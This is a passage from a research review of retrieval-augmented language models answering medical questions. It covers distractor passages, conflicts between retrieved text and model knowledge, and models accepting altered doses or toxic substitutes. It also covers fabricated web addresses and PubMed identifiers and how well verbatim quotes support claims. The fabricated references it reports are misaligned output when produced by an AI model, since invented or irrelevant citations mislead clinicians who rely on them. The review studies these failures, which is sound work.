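Subtraction fails when the two texts, H⁺ and H⁻, are nearly the same. Papers usually discuss the immune signals IL-4 and IL-13 together, so subtracting one also lowered the ranking of passages about the other, and the model chose the wrong signal. The researchers traced about 23% of failures to such overlap. They then made λ, the weight on the subtraction, shrink as the texts become more similar, for example by setting it to 1 − c, where c is their cosine similarity. The best version raised Llama's average from 55.0% to 59.8%.

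These gains probably overstate what the method would add in practice. The baseline is weak: with standard search, Llama answered only 41.8% of the yes/no questions correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison also doesn't test the models without retrieval, so part of the improvement may be recovered accuracy that poor passages had reduced. And Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the ones that answered, wrote both texts after seeing the answer options. A clinician's question comes without options, so the model would have to generate the most misleading alternative itself.

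## What goes wrong when the model has the evidence in front of it?

A model can still make mistakes when the search has found the right passages. In the oral cancer study, DeepSeek's answers were nearly perfect, with no hallucinations, when the researchers gave it the right section of the guideline. That is close to the best case, with one question, one relevant section and no other text. Models do worse when other passages surround the right one, when the task calls for a long answer, or when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training.

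### Ignoring or misreading the right passage

A model may leave relevant passages unused. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o did not use about half of the relevant passages it received.

A model can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct document. In *HealthContradict*, Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested models on 81 yes/no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight, using 920 pairs of documents that take opposite sides. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time without a document and 97.5% of the time when given only the document that supported the correct answer. But that document lowered the accuracy of two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B from 77.9% to 70.0% and Qwen2.5-7B from 83.3% to 76.7%.

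Versions of these two models with extra training on medical text scored 91.1% and 87.6% with the correct document. Without it, their advantage over the original models was much smaller, so the training seems mainly to have improved how they used the document. The models may also be biased towards answering "yes" whenever they see a document. The correct answer is "no" in about three-quarters of cases, so this bias would lower their scores even if they misread nothing.

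### Following a distractor

A distractor is a retrieved passage that looks relevant but doesn't help answer the question. For example, a passage about the right drug in the wrong disease has the same drug name and units as a useful passage, but a different number.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) pairs 1,294 questions with documents that contain the answers. Of these questions, 249 ask for drug doses from UpToDate, a reference site for clinicians. The researchers gave two models the correct document alone, then added four other documents chosen by embedding similarity.

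| Model and questions | Correct document alone | With four more documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all questions | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o, drug doses | 86.3% | 81.9% |
| Claude Opus, all questions | 93.9% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus, drug doses | 82.7% | 71.9% |

Drug doses were the hardest of the six subjects for both models, even when they were given only the right document. The test can't separate distraction from the effect of a longer prompt, and both models date from 2024.

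Unhelpful passages can also keep a model from using what it learned in training. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) cites a test of six models by Cheng and colleagues. When a passage preceded the question, the models did not use what they had learned in over 60% of cases, even if the passage was irrelevant.

### Adding details that no passage contains

When the retrieved passages lack a detail, the model still generates a likely continuation from its weights. For example, if a passage reports that a drug reduced strokes but not by how much, and the model has begun a sentence with "reduced strokes by", the next token will probably be a number.

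In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) measured unsupported content in a test that ruled out search failure. Chaganti turned 63 machine-learning papers into research questions, then gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, the sources each paper had cited (about 18 on average) and had it write a brief with citations. An automatic judge checked whether each cited claim followed from its source.

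When the model was given the right papers, the sources supported 37% of its cited claims at 400 characters per paper and 58% at 1,500. With papers found by search, the figures were 45% and 58%. Having the right papers therefore did not make the claims more faithful, but showing more of each paper did, as one would expect if the model fills gaps in the text with what it learned in training.

Even in the best condition, about 42% of cited claims lacked support. This is much worse than DeepSeek's result on the oral cancer guideline, but writing a brief from 18 papers with a 4-billion-parameter model is much harder than answering one question from one section with a large model. The automatic judge may also have missed some valid support, although scores from a second automatic judge confirmed that longer excerpts helped.

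### Merging findings from different studies or patients

A model can combine parts of different retrieved passages because they share one prompt. In the apixaban example, it could merge the doses for atrial fibrillation and for a clot into a regimen that neither passage recommends, even though every part of it appears in a source.

The chest X-ray system described earlier did this when it copied findings from other patients' reports into its drafts. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it misjudged a prolactin level in the study by Kim and colleagues.

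### Turning a limited finding into a general one

A model can omit the condition on a finding ("in patients over 75", "in this formulation") because the condition often appears in a different sentence from the finding, and sometimes in a different passage. Users' questions are also usually general, so a general answer matches them more closely than a qualified one. GPT-4o made this error in its earlier answer about the safest dose of Advil, when it turned the standard dose in a few studies into general advice.

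Retrieved evidence can also make a model sound more certain. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that OLMo-3-7B gave to four possible answers about a treatment: higher, lower, no difference and uncertain. Without evidence, the model spread its probability widely. With trial reports in the prompt, it put nearly all of its probability on one answer and almost none on "uncertain". That was reasonable for the original questions, which the researchers chose because the trials settled them. But the same thing happened when the researchers replaced the treatment in the reports with a nonsense word or a poison.

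### Losing material in a long context

A language model's attention weights add up to one across everything it reads, so each added passage competes for attention with the sentence that matters. The position of that sentence can also affect the answer. In *HealthContradict*, GPT-4o, given both documents, answered 94.5% of questions correctly when the correct document came first and 81.1% when it came last. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 83.3% and 78.8%. A small medical model did better when the correct document came last, so putting the best passage at the top won't help every system.

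Chaganti cites work by Xia in which several small models recovered the same evidence less reliably from a long input than from a compact one. Chaganti, however, found that longer excerpts produced better-supported claims. The two results may be compatible, because the longer excerpts added more text from the papers the model was citing, whereas a typical long prompt adds other documents. Eighteen excerpts of 1,500 characters also make a fairly short prompt by current standards.

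### When a passage contradicts the model

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two passages. Wu and colleagues designed ClashEval mainly to study the first kind. They asked each question without a document, then asked it again with a document in which they had changed the answer by a measured amount. For doses, they used ten altered values, from 0.1 to 10 times the true figure.

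One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The correct answer in the dataset is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when given no document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (unaltered) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the genuine document. It rejected a dose ten times too high but accepted one 50% too high. Across ClashEval, models were similarly less likely to follow a document the further it was from the truth, and the more probability they had given their own answer, so they were most vulnerable to plausible errors.

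The next table covers the cases where either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

| Model | Followed the document when only the model was right | Followed the document when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 90.3% |
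| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 84.1% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but accepted correct ones just as often, so a model can resist misleading evidence and still accept corrections as readily.

Wu and colleagues also tried a simple rule for choosing between the answers written with and without the document. The rule converts each answer's probability to a percentile and picks the answer with the higher one. The conversion is needed because answers written from a document nearly always have high probabilities. The rule raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate at which the model wrongly kept its own answer rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

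### Newer models defer unless told otherwise

Jeripity Venkata tested five newer models on 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each model saw a sentence stating a false answer, followed by the question. In another version, the model first gave its own answer and then saw the sentence. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

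| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct answer to check the document against. But GPT-5.5 accepted 98.7% of false sentences even about the best-known subjects. It can reject nearly all of them when told to, so it seems to defer to the document by default rather than fail to recall the answer.

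Medical tests show a similar tendency. When the models were given only the incorrect *HealthContradict* document, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.2% to 42.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Part of the drop comes from the models following instructions, because they were prompted to answer based on the document.

Mo and colleagues tested when models stop deferring to the evidence they are given. In 203 questions comparing treatments, and in the trial reports that answer them, they replaced the treatment with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. The nine models, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly reached the same conclusions as they had from the real trials. Even when the models were told to be sceptical, their rates of "uncertain" answers were at most 13 percentage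 points higher for the altered treatments than for the real ones.

The questions typically begin "Given these studies", so a model could reasonably take them to be only about what the reports contain, but a clinician would still point out that mustard gas is not a treatment. In up to 80% of cases involving toxic substances, the models' reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. Adding warnings from another model made two small models slightly more uncertain, as did showing them the answers they had given before reading the reports, but both models still tended to follow the reports.

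### Why no fixed rule settles the conflict

A model that always follows the retrieved evidence will copy a wrong dose from it, while one that always keeps its own answer will miss changes to guidelines, which defeats a main purpose of retrieval. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites an analysis in which the model and the retrieved evidence disagreed in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the evidence in 52.6%, so always trusting one side would resolve only about half of them correctly.

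Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, put the dilemma into mathematical form. Let π be the share of passages that are right. A system with a fixed rule then has an average score of

score = π · (score with right passages) + (1 − π) · (score with wrong passages)

This is a straight line in π. The best possible score at each π is the highest point on any of these lines, so the best scores form a convex curve. A fixed rule matches the curve only at values of π where it is the best rule.

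Applying the earlier break-even calculation to the *HealthContradict* results gives a rough estimate of when reading a document helps. For GPT-4o, reading one document beats reading none if π, the share of documents that are right, exceeds (77.5 − 64.5) / (97.5 − 64.5), or 39%. For GPT-4.1-mini, the threshold is 71%. At 60%, reading a document would help the larger model and harm the smaller one.

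To do better than a fixed rule, a system needs evidence about which side is right in each conflict. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the passage is right = odds before looking × (probability of the signal if the passage is right / probability of the signal if the model is right)

Suppose that when a retrieved passage and the model disagree, the passage is right twice as often as the model. A signal that is three times as likely when the model is right as when the passage is right lowers the odds in favour of the passage from 2 to 2/3, so the system should now favour the model. A signal that is equally likely in both cases leaves the odds at 2.

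Pham Van and Tran show that the size of the disagreement between a model and a supplied passage does not indicate whether the model's own answer is right. AdaCAD, an earlier method, compares the model's token probabilities with and without the passage and pushes the answer further towards the passage when the difference is larger. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, the average push was almost the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367). On 267 questions where the model knew the answer but the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% when the model read the facts normally. When the supplied facts were right, AdaCAD scored higher than any other method tested.

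### Testing rules for arbitration

Pham Van and Tran built a system that separately collects evidence from the model's memory. The model lists relevant facts in six runs, and a small trained network estimates how reliable each fact is, partly from how often it recurs. The user sets π, and the system abstains if no answer has a probability above one half.

When Qwen3.5-35B could answer a question from memory but was given wrong facts, it answered correctly 8.2% of the time with ordinary reading. Adding the list of remembered facts raised this to 67.0%. The full system's score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 45.3, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method.

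Results elsewhere were less clear. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained errors, the system beat ten of eleven methods with Qwen and tied with the eleventh. With Llama, a method that ignored the documents did better than the system. On questions about housing law, which Qwen mostly got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0, while ordinary reading scored 11.4. The system also relies on the user to set π, which few developers will know for their own collection.

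A prompt is an easier way to set a rule, but its wording can make answers worse. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, wrote true and false passages for 3,629 questions about news events. The ordinary prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge. A "verify" prompt told them to check the passage's reliability and then answer from it or abstain. On events from before the models' training cutoffs, GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the false answers with the ordinary prompt and 74.8% with the verify prompt. Its accuracy with true passages fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mainly because it abstained.

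The problem came from telling models to treat the passage as the primary source. When Lai and Huang gave the passage priority without asking for a check, models also adopted more false answers, and adding the check reduced the number. A different prompt, which warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's knowledge, recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the answers that the verify prompt had displaced. It changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

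That prompt may be less safe in medicine. Treatment recommendations can change, unlike a news event from 2021, so giving priority to the model's knowledge could preserve an outdated answer. Prior knowledge also can't help with events after the model's cutoff. On those, GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers under the ordinary prompt.

Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026), in *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, compared ways of resolving conflicts between a model's training and the passages it is given on medical questions. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro either sound evidence or passages another model had written to support a particular wrong answer. Astute RAG has the model write down relevant information from its training and reconcile it with the passages. InstructRAG has the model explain which passages help before it answers. The researchers' own method, Med-TrustRouter, produces five candidate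 answers and uses a trained controller to choose one.

| Method | Misleading passages, licensing questions | Misleading passages, harder questions | Sound passages, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 86.4% | 72.9% | 48.1% |
| Standard RAG | 54.7% | 34.1% | 69.7% |
| Astute RAG | 91.1% | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| InstructRAG | 91.1% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Med-TrustRouter | 88.1% | 68.2% | 70.5% |

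Standard RAG does badly at resisting misleading passages, and answering without retrieval does badly because it loses the benefit of sound ones. Astute RAG resists most misleading passages but also loses much of that benefit. InstructRAG does slightly better than Med-TrustRouter in all three columns. The router's overall lead comes largely from other tests, where the researchers supplied a faulty chain of reasoning instead of a faulty passage. The router also needs almost six model calls per question. For retrieved passages alone, these results favour having the model explain its evidence over training a controller.

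CLEAR, a system by Wang and colleagues, writes separate answers from the model's memory, a local medical collection and a web search. When the web answer contradicts the other two, the system accepts it only if the evidence is credible and directly addresses the disagreement. On specialist board questions, CLEAR raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-9B from 66.6% without retrieval to 73.7%, while standard RAG reached 66.9%. The stronger o3-mini improved only from 84.1% to 85.0% with CLEAR and fell to 80.8% with standard RAG. On a set of realistic health conversations, CLEAR reduced o3-mini's score from 0.33 to 0.24. Some of the smaller model's gains may have come from the web search, which ran on GPT-4o.

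### Copying and recall inside the network

*ReDeEP* (2024) traces the balance between the retrieved passage and the model's stored knowledge to two kinds of component. Copying heads are attention heads that carry information from the prompt into the output, and Knowledge FFNs are feed-forward layers that add information stored during training. Both add to the residual stream, a running set of numbers from which the model computes the next token's probabilities.

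When the model hallucinated, its copying heads captured the supplied text less accurately and its knowledge layers added more from memory than when it knew the true answer. Both problems are therefore worst on questions the model can't answer by itself, which most need retrieval. ReDeEP estimates the two contributions separately and uses them to predict hallucination. A companion method, AARF, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the knowledge layers.

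This kind of detector checks whether an answer is faithful to the supplied documents. It should miss GPT-4o's 45 mg olanzapine answer, because the model copied that dose from a false document. It could also flag a true statement that came from the model's training rather than the documents. Even an excellent detection score therefore wouldn't show that an answer is safe to use.

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which attention heads that had favoured the context switched to favouring memory, or the reverse, when the conflict between the two changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably steer a model towards either source.

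A passage can change how the model represents a word. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B to distinguish medical treatments from everyday objects. They then applied it to a trial report in which the word "toaster" replaced the real treatment. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently identified the toaster as a treatment. Inserting the word into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. But the original knowledge may not be lost. Pham Van and Tran cite research that found both competing answers represented inside a model that stated only one.

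### Have newer models reduced these errors?

Newer models generally score higher than older ones on the same test when given the right document. In ClashEval, GPT-3.5 answered 87.9% of questions correctly with the true document, and GPT-4o answered 94.1%. In FutureBench, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.2% with true passages about older events, and GPT-5.1 scored 92.3%. Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable, so these figures don't show whether GPT-5.1 reads better than GPT-4o. All four models are older than the best available in late 2026.

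Part of GPT-5.1's lead seems to come from information learned in training. On events after the models' training cutoffs, its accuracy with true passages was 86.9%, almost the same as GPT-4.1-mini's 86.6%. Those results are the better guide to how a model will handle a new guideline or a newly approved drug. About one in eight of GPT-5.1's answers about these events was wrong or missing, even though the passage it was given contained the right answer.

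## Do the citations exist, and do they support the claims?

Readers have the best chance of noticing that a model has merged, overstated or ignored the passages in its prompt if they check the citations. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three tests of a citation: whether its source is real, whether the source supports the statement it is attached to, and whether the source is good enough for the reader's situation and plans. The third test depends on the source's study design, date, population and authority.

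Suppose a model generates a recommendation to start the patient in the apixaban example on 10 mg twice daily. If it cites a page that was never published, the citation doesn't exist. If it cites passage B, which gives only the usual dose of 5 mg, the citation exists but doesn't support the claim. Passage C gives 10 mg for the first seven days, so a citation to C exists and supports the dose. But C is about clots in the deep veins, and this patient has atrial fibrillation, so C is an inadequate source for the decision.

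### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, applied the existence test to web addresses. Their software requested each page. If the server returned an error or didn't respond, they counted the address as non-resolving and looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They call an address stale if the archive has a copy, because a page once existed there, and hallucinated if it has none. So

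hallucinated addresses = non-resolving addresses − stale addresses

The researchers used two datasets, DRBench and ExpertQA. DRBench contains many systems' answers to 100 research questions in Chinese and English. These answers include 53,090 addresses, about 23,000 of them from the ten systems the researchers analysed. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, and three models with web search produced 168,021 addresses in answering them. On DRBench, between 3% and 13% of each system's addresses were hallucinated. The table shows five of the ten systems.

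| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Research agents search many times and write long reports with citations. Gemini's and OpenAI's agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight simpler systems. The gap comes mainly from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems.

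All of GPT-4o's broken addresses were hallucinated, which suggests it wrote some addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Most of the broken addresses from OpenAI's agent were stale, as would happen if it found them through an outdated search index.

These rates are approximate. The Wayback Machine hasn't archived every page, so some real pages that have disappeared were counted as hallucinated. But the researchers did not count an address as broken if its server refused automated visits. They think their rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

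In ExpertQA's healthcare and medicine questions, Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of web addresses did not resolve for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include stale addresses. Many of the broken ones were probably real pages once, because the researchers took them from the search tools' own records. Medicine was among the worst fields, perhaps because health organisations often move or remove pages when guidance changes.

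Longer lists of sources were not more reliable. Across all fields, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 URLs per question, of which 8.5% (about four) were broken. Gemini gave 11, of which 4.2% were broken, or about one for every two questions.

Software can easily detect a broken link. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool, urlhealth, that reports whether an address is live, stale or probably hallucinated. The models could check their citations and replace bad ones before they finished. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that did not resolve fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude.

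The true rates are probably a little higher. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a full browser, 11% were dead, which would add one or two percentage points. The tool also helps only if the model acts on its reports. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers did not work.

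### Real papers on the wrong subject

Checking that a citation exists is much less useful for PubMed identifiers, the numbers PubMed assigns to papers. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) gave models 36 scenarios about three pairs of easily confused rare neuromuscular diseases. They gave the models no documents to read, prompted them to cite an identifier for every claim, and then looked up each identifier.

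| Model | Identifiers | Paper in the right field | Paper in the wrong field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence, so a made-up number of the right length usually belongs to a real paper. About 94% of Opus 4.6's identifiers therefore match real papers, but most of those papers are in unrelated fields. A paper counted as "in the right field" if it was about neuromuscular disease, whether or not it supported the claim. Ahmed and colleagues warn that a clinician who spot-checks a citation may find a real paper and not notice that it discusses another disease.

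Without the instruction to cite, the models gave almost no identifiers. Sonnet 4.6 instead wrote references such as "Wolfe et al., 2016". A PubMed search for that reference returns more than 600 papers, and the researchers estimate that finding the right one takes two to five minutes per claim.

Some newer products invent few or no references. *Trust, truth and transparency* compares nine AI models on surgical information. Five, including Grok 4 and a version of ChatGPT-5, invented no references, while Grok 3 invented 34% of those it gave. Some of the invented references imitated pages from institutions such as the Mayo Clinic.

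Ahmed and colleagues built a system that answers from a network of medical facts, each stored with the identifier of the paper it came from. All 203 identifiers in its answers led to papers in the right field. GPT-4.1 then compared 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. It found only two contradictions, which the researchers report as 99% agreement, but the abstracts directly supported only 53% of the claims. Another 46% of the claims cited papers whose abstracts were on the right topic but didn't state the claim.

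### Measuring support

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automatically checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. A language model writes a question from a medical web page, and the model being tested answers it and lists sources. Software downloads the sources and splits the answer into single statements. A judge model compares every statement with every source. A statement passes if at least one source supports it, and an answer passes if all its statements pass.

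The researchers tested seven models, all now old, on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

A preprint of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), gives more detail on an earlier set of five models. The web addresses that GPT-4 with web search cited worked 99% of the time. But the model gave no source at all in more than 20% of its answers, so part of its shortfall came from missing rather than misleading citations. Nearly 80% of its answers passed for questions from Mayo Clinic pages, compared with about 30% for questions from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Forum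 questions are more open-ended, and an answer often has to draw on several sources.

SourceCheckup doesn't penalise a model for adding irrelevant sources to good ones. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, use two measures that separate these problems:

- citation recall is the share of statements that their citations, taken together, fully support
- citation precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement.

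Suppose the apixaban answer cites both A and B for the statement that the patient needs 2.5 mg because of age and weight. Recall is 1, because A supports the whole statement. Precision is ½, because B gives only the usual dose.

In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered biomedical questions from memory, and a retriever then attached PubMed documents to each statement. Citation recall was 80% and precision 81%, so the documents often supported the statements even though GPT-4o had answered without them. In ordinary RAG, a model can also generate text from its weights and then attach citations to it. Rao and colleagues cite work by Wallat and colleagues in which this was true of up to 57% of citations.

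### From claim to quote to full support

When a citation links to a whole guideline, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could instead support every claim with a short verbatim quote, so that a clinician could check it without opening another document.

The test questions came from four American Heart Association and American Diabetes Association guidelines, which cover high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of cardiovascular disease. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a direct question, a case about one patient and a question about how to discuss a decision with a patient. Another model selected the relevant sections for each question. All fourteen models under test received the same sections, so differences in search can't explain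 differences in their results.

The evaluation has four steps:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. Software checks whether the claim has a citation.
3. Software checks whether the quote in the citation appears in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses.
4. A judge model reads the question, the claim and its quotes, and decides whether the quotes support the claim fully, partly or not at all, or contradict it.

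The table shows how many of each model's claims passed each step, for eight of the fourteen models. The last column also counts claims for which a later search found the missing evidence in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | Fully supported | Fully supported after the later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
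| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The two small models at the bottom lost many claims in the early steps. Nearly a third of Haiku 4.5's quotes didn't match the source. GPT-4.1-mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where the software credited them only to the last claim. The larger models lost almost no claims until the final step. Opus 5 gave a verbatim quote for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them.

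### A partly supported claim

In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. It quoted the guideline verbatim.

| Part of the claim | In the quote? |
|---|---|
| Counsel the patient about aspirin | Yes |
| 81 mg a day | Yes |
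| To reduce the risk of preeclampsia | Yes |
| Start at 12 weeks | No |

The judge therefore rated the claim as partly supported. The extra detail matches the US Preventive Services Task Force's recommendation to start aspirin after 12 weeks in women at high risk, but a reader who has only the quote can't confirm it.

In another example, GLM-5.2's answer included doses for two statins and the claim that they can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quote named both drugs and the patients who should get them, but didn't include the doses or the percentage. In both examples the missing details were numbers, which a clinician most needs to check.

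Of the 401 claims that Opus 5's quotes did not fully support, 347 contained an added detail like these. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, nine extended a recommendation to a wider group of patients, and five presented an association as a cause. Across all fourteen models, the judge found only two contradictions among about 7,000 claims with quotes.

### Why the quotes fell short

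Zhang and colleagues had a language model search the guideline sections that each model had read for text supporting the details missing from its quotations. Software then checked that this text appeared in the guideline. The search found supporting text for 316 of the 345 Opus 5 claims with missing details, which raised the model's share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 shrank from 38.5 points to 7.6. Opus 5 had therefore taken most of its claims from the guidelines but quoted too little of the text. The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1% because the researchers compared the judge with human annotators but report no such comparison for the later search.

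The instructions contributed to the problem. The researchers asked for an answer of two or three short sentences and a short quote for each claim, which encourages a model to pack several facts into a sentence and quote support for only one. When they instead asked for a quote that supports every point in the claim, the share of fully supported claims rose to 54.0% for Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. Across all the models, the quotes became about 27% longer on average.

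Opus 5 also wrote longer claims, which need more evidence. Among claims with verbatim quotes, 52% of Opus 5's had at least 35 words, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length explains only part of the gap between their success rates on these claims, which were 38% for Opus 5 and 77% for GPT-5.4. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4 and kept its success rate at each length, its overall rate would have been about 45%.

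These conditions favour the models, because the guidelines always contained the answer and the model that selected sections found the right section for about 92% of the questions. The later search would recover less if the documents didn't contain the answer.

### Missing support is not falsity

A claim can be true but unsupported, as the aspirin claim shows, or supported but false. GPT-4o's answer that the maximum dose of olanzapine is 45 mg would pass the support test, because the altered document contained that dose. The 37.1% for Opus 5 is therefore not an accuracy rate, and the other 62.9% of its claims are not necessarily false.

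Wu and colleagues chose to measure whether sources support a medical claim because this can be checked against a text, while even experts can disagree about whether the claim is true. They add that a system could score perfectly by copying sentences from its sources, so evaluations should also measure the quality of the answer.

People also make citation errors. According to *Teaching the Atomic Sentence Method for Source-Verified, AI-Assisted Literature Synthesis*, about one in four citations in medical journal articles misreported its source before language models existed. That figure comes from a different kind of text and a different counting method, so it isn't a direct benchmark for the models.

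### Do automated judges agree with experts?

In the SourceCheckup preprint, three doctors rated whether the source supported the statement in 284 statement-source pairs. The GPT-4 judge agreed with the doctors' majority view 88.0% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.2% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favors the judge, because a majority view is less erratic than one doctor's opinion. The judge agreed with individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with one another. Doctors also confirmed the judge's verdict on 105 of 110 statements it had marked as unsupported.

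In Zhang and colleagues' study, two of the authors rated 70 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.86 between the judge and one author, 0.81 between the judge and the other, and 0.85 between the two authors.

In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the human. Of the 30 claims that the judge called partly supported, one author rated four as fully supported and the other rated five that way. If the same proportion held for Opus 5, its quotes would fully support about 46% of its claims instead of 37%. When Grok 4.3 was the judge instead, the share of GPT-5.4's quoted claims with full support fell from 77% to 64% and Opus 5's fell from 38% to 30%, but the large gap between the two models remained.

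An automated judge also needs access to the source. Ahmed and colleagues found that language models rated fabricated citations as valid when they had no external data to check them against. Claim checkers trained to catch unsupported statements before a reader sees them need the same access.

### Is the source adequate?

Quoting a source verbatim doesn't show that the source is suitable for the decision. The collection Zhang and colleagues used includes a 2019 guideline on preventing cardiovascular disease and a 2026 guideline on cholesterol. A model could quote outdated advice on statins from the 2019 guideline and still pass every step of the evaluation.

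Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, graded 1,517 references from nine chatbots. They scored each reference from 1 to 4 on five criteria, including how current, relevant and authoritative it was. ChatGPT's references averaged 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan-TurboS's averaged 11.65.

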